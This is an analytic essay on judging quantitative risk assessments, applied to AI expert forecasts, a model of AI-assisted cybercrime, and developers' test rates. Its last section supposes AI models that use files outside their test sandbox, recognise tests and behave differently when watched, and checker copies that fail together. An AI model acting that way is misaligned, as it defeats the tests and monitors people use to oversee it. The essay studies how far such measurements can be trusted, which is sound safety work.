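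The grade may also depend on the reviewer. One reviewer of the gluten assessment found mainly Level One flaws, while another found mainly Level Four flaws. Rae and colleagues suggest that fixing the Level One flaws would probably make the Level Four comments irrelevant. Even if so, someone who heard only from the second reviewer would have thought much better of the assessment. Nobody has measured how often two people who apply the model to the same report assign it the same level. QRA failed this kind of reliability test in the benchmark exercises.

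Rae, McDermid and Alexander argue for the order of the levels. A reviewer who doesn't know the purpose or assumptions of an assessment cannot judge whether its data were suitable, so the reviewer has to look for gaps in the record first. The argument is convincing for Level One, but the line between Levels Two and Three depends on how much damage each flaw usually does, which they decided by judgement.

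There is also no evidence that assessments at higher levels make better predictions. Researchers could test this by grading assessments of fairly common accidents without looking at the accident records, then checking whether those at higher levels had smaller errors. Rae and colleagues call the model a hypothesis that needs evaluation, and write that they "do not claim, and could not demonstrate" that it will prove definitive.

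Rae, McDermid and Alexander drew their eight uses of QRA from a collection of real assessment reports, which Rae and Hawkins described in 2012, but they checked the flaws only against other sources.

### Who has used it

The University of York submitted the 2014 paper to the UK's 2021 national assessment of university research and reported 38 citations. According to the submission, the paper influenced how other researchers reason about QRA, including Goerlandt and colleagues in their review of validity, and Zeng and Zio used its levels to structure a review process. Universities write these statements to earn a high score, so they are not neutral evidence of influence.

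The process appears to be the one Zeng and Zio (2017) developed in *A classification-based framework for trustworthiness assessment of quantitative risk analysis*. They rate an assessment on six criteria, including the completeness of its documentation, its coverage of accident scenarios and the quality of its data. A statistical classifier, trained on examples that experts have graded, then predicts how trustworthy the experts would consider a new assessment. Several of the criteria resemble groups of flaws in the maturity model, but a classifier of this type weighs all six together, so strong data can partly make up for weak documentation, which the 2014 rule does not allow.

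Zeng and Zio tested their method on ten artificial scenarios and found that it could accurately imitate various experts. That would save experts time, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about which assessments to trust.

In *Analysis Quality Test Battery*, Lathrop, Roed and colleagues (2019) set out tests for analyses that support decisions about risk, and said reviewers should apply all of them. The Society for Risk Analysis, an international scholarly society, published a version called the Risk Analysis Quality Test in 2020. It has 76 questions, about as many as there are flaws in the maturity model, but it has no levels. The reviewer ends up with a list of shortfalls, and the society wants decision makers to take into account any that nobody can fix.

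Lathrop, Dikmen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defining and assessing risk analysis quality* that a working group compiled the questions from its knowledge of risk science and from shortfalls its members had seen in practice. They describe using the test to evaluate the reporting of risks in a large project, to improve descriptions of risk, and to make an organisation more aware of risk. *Lessons identified from applications of the Risk Analysis Quality Test Release 1.0* covers early uses in three fields, some to judge past assessments and others to design new ones. Such trials can show that people find the questions helpful. As with the maturity model, it is unknown whether analyses that do well on them are more accurate.

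A full review of 76 questions is a lot of work, and some buyers need to judge an analysis before it exists. Maritime authorities, for example, often have to choose a consultant from written bids. In *Towards practical definitions of quality of maritime risk analyses during procurement processes*, Backer Johnsen, Laurila-Pant and colleagues (2025) turned the questions that seemed most relevant into two draft checklists, one for writing a call for bids and one for comparing the bids. They suggest that further work could lead to more structured criteria, "perhaps similar to a maturity model".

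Rae and colleagues also hoped that researchers would use their levels to compare whole industries, and to see whether assessments are better where risks are higher or where organisations have more experience of safety work. They expected an organisation that produces one or two Level One assessments to keep producing them, so correcting the underlying causes would be cheaper than repairing each report. Nobody appears to have published a survey that grades a whole sector's assessments by these levels.

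## Judging risk numbers for AI systems

Neither of the two QRA papers is about AI. This section extends their procedure to AI risk numbers, and Rae, McDermid and Alexander might not agree with every step.

People use at least three kinds of risk number for AI. An expert may state a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Analysts may model a harm, such as cybercrime, from test results and experts' estimates. A developer may report how often a system misbehaved in tests. These numbers can be wrong for different reasons, so it helps to identify the kind of number before judging it.

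### When an expert's probability deserves extra weight

There is no accident record for AI catastrophes, so an estimate of their probability is mostly somebody's judgement. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed research from several fields to find out when experts' judgements about rare accidents deserve more weight than other people's.

Rae, McDermid and Alexander compare estimating a risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. A guess is accurate if it is close to the true number. Someone who gives ranges is well calibrated if the ranges they claim to be 90% sure of contain the true number nine times out of ten. Experts tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate, which makes them overconfident.

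An expert might estimate a risk better than other people by knowing more facts, being good at forecasting, or understanding the causes. For major accidents, the facts help little because there are too few past cases. Forecasting skill comes from practice with feedback, which someone who estimates one-in-a-million risks almost never gets. Rae and Alexander think an understanding of causes can plausibly justify giving an expert's estimate extra weight, but only where the causes are local and well understood. Scientists can predict how carbon dioxide will affect the temperature much better than they can predict how governments will respond. Similarly, an AI researcher may know how a training method changes a model, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on what companies, governments and criminals do over decades.

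Averaging several experts' answers often helps, because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. Suppose two experts put a risk at 2% and 10%, and the truth is 5%. Their errors are 3 and 5 percentage points, or 4 on average, but the average of their answers is 6%, which is off by only 1. Averaging doesn't help when everyone errs in the same direction. If the truth is 1%, the experts' errors are 1 and 9 points, or 5 on average, and the averaged answer is also off by 5.

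Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated ways of combining opinions improve on simple ones. They want researchers to stop using such methods to make definite claims about risk.

### Forecasts that can be checked

Some people seem to forecast better than others. Rae and Alexander describe a large competition that picked out "superforecasters", people unusually good at predicting real events. The questions were about the news, especially politics, so the winners may simply have known more about current affairs.

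Forecasters of AI progress can also get feedback, because benchmark scores soon become known. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) accept a good record of predicting such milestones as evidence that a forecaster will predict later ones well.

A forecast that is easy to check may still be of little use to a government. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by results in graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but thought this definition was too weak for the forecast to mean much for policy.

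Someone who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do may still be wrong about how much harm it will cause, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting catastrophes.

### Whether extinction probabilities should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs to be able to justify a probability before using it to restrict people's freedom. Scientists can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases, and there is no reliable theory for calculating its probability.

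That leaves personal judgement, on which people differ enormously. In late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months in a tournament trying to persuade each other about such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

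Few participants changed their minds. Their estimates were about as unreliable as those in the benchmark exercises for chemical plants. Even the middle half of the AI experts' estimates covered a 48-fold range.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but loses very few points. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

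Their conclusion that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration is too strong. Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough to detect it under the logarithmic scoring rule. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore test forecasters on rare events by asking about many such events.

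It would still be unclear whether skill at those questions carries over to questions about extinction. Rae and Alexander describe a similar dispute, then 25 years old, about giving more weight to experts who do well on practice questions. Critics of the method see no reason to believe that good performance carries over to the real question, while its defender Roger Cooke sees no reason to doubt that good calibration does.

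Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published probabilities are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts. If so, averaging the forecasts would not remove the error. They leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Their argument is therefore good evidence that the numbers are unreliable, but not that the risk is small.

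Molly Hickman, then working at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argued, among other things, that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much.

She also values numbers for showing how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Meanwhile, some news articles were still predicting that Russia wouldn't invade.

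In another of Hickman's examples, someone thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million and the chance of a particular huge cyberattack is 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These beliefs contradict each other, because 1% times one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the person's total. The mistake supports Hickman's use of numbers, since nobody could have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "more worried".

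Her uses for probabilities need much less accuracy than the use Narayanan and Kapoor criticize. A government that would restrict AI if the risk were 1%, but not if it were 0.01%, has to know which figure is closer to the truth, and the tournament gives little reason to think anyone knows. But it can notice that the same group of people has become more worried since last year as long as they answer consistently.

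### Reviewing a model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Some analysts break a risk into parts and estimate each part. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, in a project led by the non-profit SaferAI. For each kind, they calculated:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

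The team first estimated the damage without AI. Then experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve increasingly hard tasks from two benchmarks of hacking skill. The team invited 43 human experts, and the nine who accepted worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the team used five experts simulated by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

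Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want risk models to support statements like "we can be 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion", which developers and regulators could compare with a limit. For that, the numbers must be accurate about the real world, which is the strongest of the three claims about QRA. The cybercrime paper claims less and warns in its summary, where a busy reader will see it, against using its exact numbers for decisions yet.

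**Level One.** The ransomware scenario is well documented, with definitions of the attacker, the victim and what counts as an attempt, and explanations for nearly every estimate. It has small lapses, such as describing a benchmark as having 40 vulnerabilities in one place and 47 tasks in another. The team also planned to release the code and full prompts for the simulated experts separately, so a reader with only the paper could not repeat that part. A strict reviewer might stop at Level One because of these gaps.

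**Level Two.** The ransomware figures contradict each other. Without AI, an attack has to get through nine technical steps that can fail, and their most likely chances of success multiply to:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064

But when Murray and colleagues worked out how many attempts a criminal group makes each year, they assumed that about 10% succeed. They estimated 150 attempts from the staff time available, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the number of ransoms a group might need to keep going. They settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. With a success rate of 6.4%, the estimates of 350 and 400 would rise to about 550 and 625, both above the top of that range.

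A reader who notices this can allow for it. The number of attempts without AI might be too low by a factor of about three, but much of that error cancels out in the paper's main results, which compare the risk with AI to the risk without it.

The results are harder to defend for two other scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. In both, the model shows less risk when attackers use the AI of 2025 than when they use none. The simulated experts did expect AI tools to hinder some attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that these experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI had, and this alone can lower the estimated risk.

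The effect is easy to reproduce. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model calculates the average as:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of criminal groups without AI is 10, with a range of 1 to 40. The average is 13.5. If a simulated expert estimates that AI will raise the most likely number to 11, with a range of 8 to 14, the average falls to 11. The model then shows fewer attackers with AI, even though the most likely number rose. The same effect could be making the increase look smaller than it should in the other scenarios with simulated experts.

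The ransomware scenario is also a small benchmark exercise, because human and simulated experts both assessed it. Their probabilities for individual steps differed by only 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies three such quantities, so halving each one would make the total eight times lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ more than tenfold, which means at least one was wrong by a factor of more than three.

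Nobody knows which group's estimates were closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but all five were the same language model given different job descriptions, so they probably shared many errors. Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models gave reasonable forecasts of future events, but they call for more work on whether such estimates are valid in risk models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on how to evaluate panels of simulated experts, which would ideally happen before anyone uses them in a risk model.

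The model leaves out important factors, including improved defences, entirely new kinds of attack, and safeguards that might stop criminals from using an AI's full abilities. Murray and colleagues disclose all of these, so the omissions are not flaws in themselves, but they mean the model does not forecast total cybercrime.

**Level Three.** The steps of an attack are not independent, because a badly run company is likely to be weak against several of them. Suppose an attack has nine steps, and each works 90% of the time against the badly run half of companies and 30% of the time against the other half. An expert who uses the 60% average for every step will put the attack's overall chance of success at 1%. The true figure is 19%, almost all of it from the badly run companies.

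Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. An expert who answers correctly will raise the later probabilities, because an attack that has already got through five steps is probably aimed at a badly run company. But experts can easily forget this adjustment, and the Bayesian network (a diagram of how probabilities depend on each other) that combines their answers cannot correct the mistake.

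The model's "state of the art" also dates from October 2025. Users can enter newer benchmark results, but the human experts were much less certain about the quantities for the most capable AI.

**Level Four.** Some of the disagreements were about questions that existing evidence cannot settle. In the human experts' workshop, some thought AI would bring many new criminals into ransomware. Others replied that getting accepted by an established criminal operation, which may demand a large deposit, is the main barrier, not technical skill. No data yet link a benchmark score to a change in real attacks.

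Overall, the assessment belongs at Level Two at best. Murray and colleagues think the results can still help to set priorities, but the problem with narrow ranges affects some scenarios more than others and could change how they rank. The discussion of what limits criminals seems more useful than the totals, and a defender could act on it without trusting any of the totals.

Ransomware attacks, unlike extinction, happen often enough to test a model's predictions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, analysts can look for the mistake. They would have to account for better defences and unreported attacks, but they would still get feedback.

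### Reading a test rate as a deployment rate

Developers also count how often their models misbehave in tests. Suppose a developer tests a model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off, and the model uses files from outside the sandbox in 3% of scenarios, compared with 40% for an earlier model.

Such a number has a firmer basis than an expert's guess because it comes from counting things that happened. But it is a rate per test scenario, and the test cannot show how often ordinary work offers the same opportunity for the behaviour, which may be much less often. At a rate of 3% per opportunity, the behaviour would occur in 3 of every 100,000 tasks if one task in 1,000 offered the opportunity, and in 300 if one in ten did.

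The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. This is a safe assumption for a pump, which starts or fails whether or not anyone is testing it. But an AI model may recognise a test from how the scenario is written, and may then behave differently.

Suppose the model suspects a test in 95% of the scenarios. Only the other 5% then show what it does without that suspicion. If all the misbehaviour happened in those scenarios, the rate there would be:

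3% / 5% = 60%

If none of it did, the rate would be zero. The overall figure of 3% is consistent with any rate from zero to 60%, so we can learn very little from it about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. This doesn't make 60% likely, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

Testers could count the unsuspecting cases separately, but 1,000 scenarios would include only about 50 of them. Even if the model behaved well in all 50, its true rate of bad behavior in such cases could still be as high as 6%.

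Comparisons between models have the same problem. Errors that two numbers share often cancel, but the newer model may recognise tests more often than the earlier one did. If so, some of the fall from 40% to 3% may come from that difference rather than from better behaviour.

Common-cause failures also affect risk numbers for AI systems. Suppose a company uses a second copy of a model to check the first, and each copy goes wrong 3% of the time. The copies have the same training, so whatever causes one to fail may well cause the other to fail too. If their failures were independent, both would go wrong together about once in 1,100 times. If even a tenth of the first copy's failures had a cause that also made the second fail, both would go wrong together at least three times as often.
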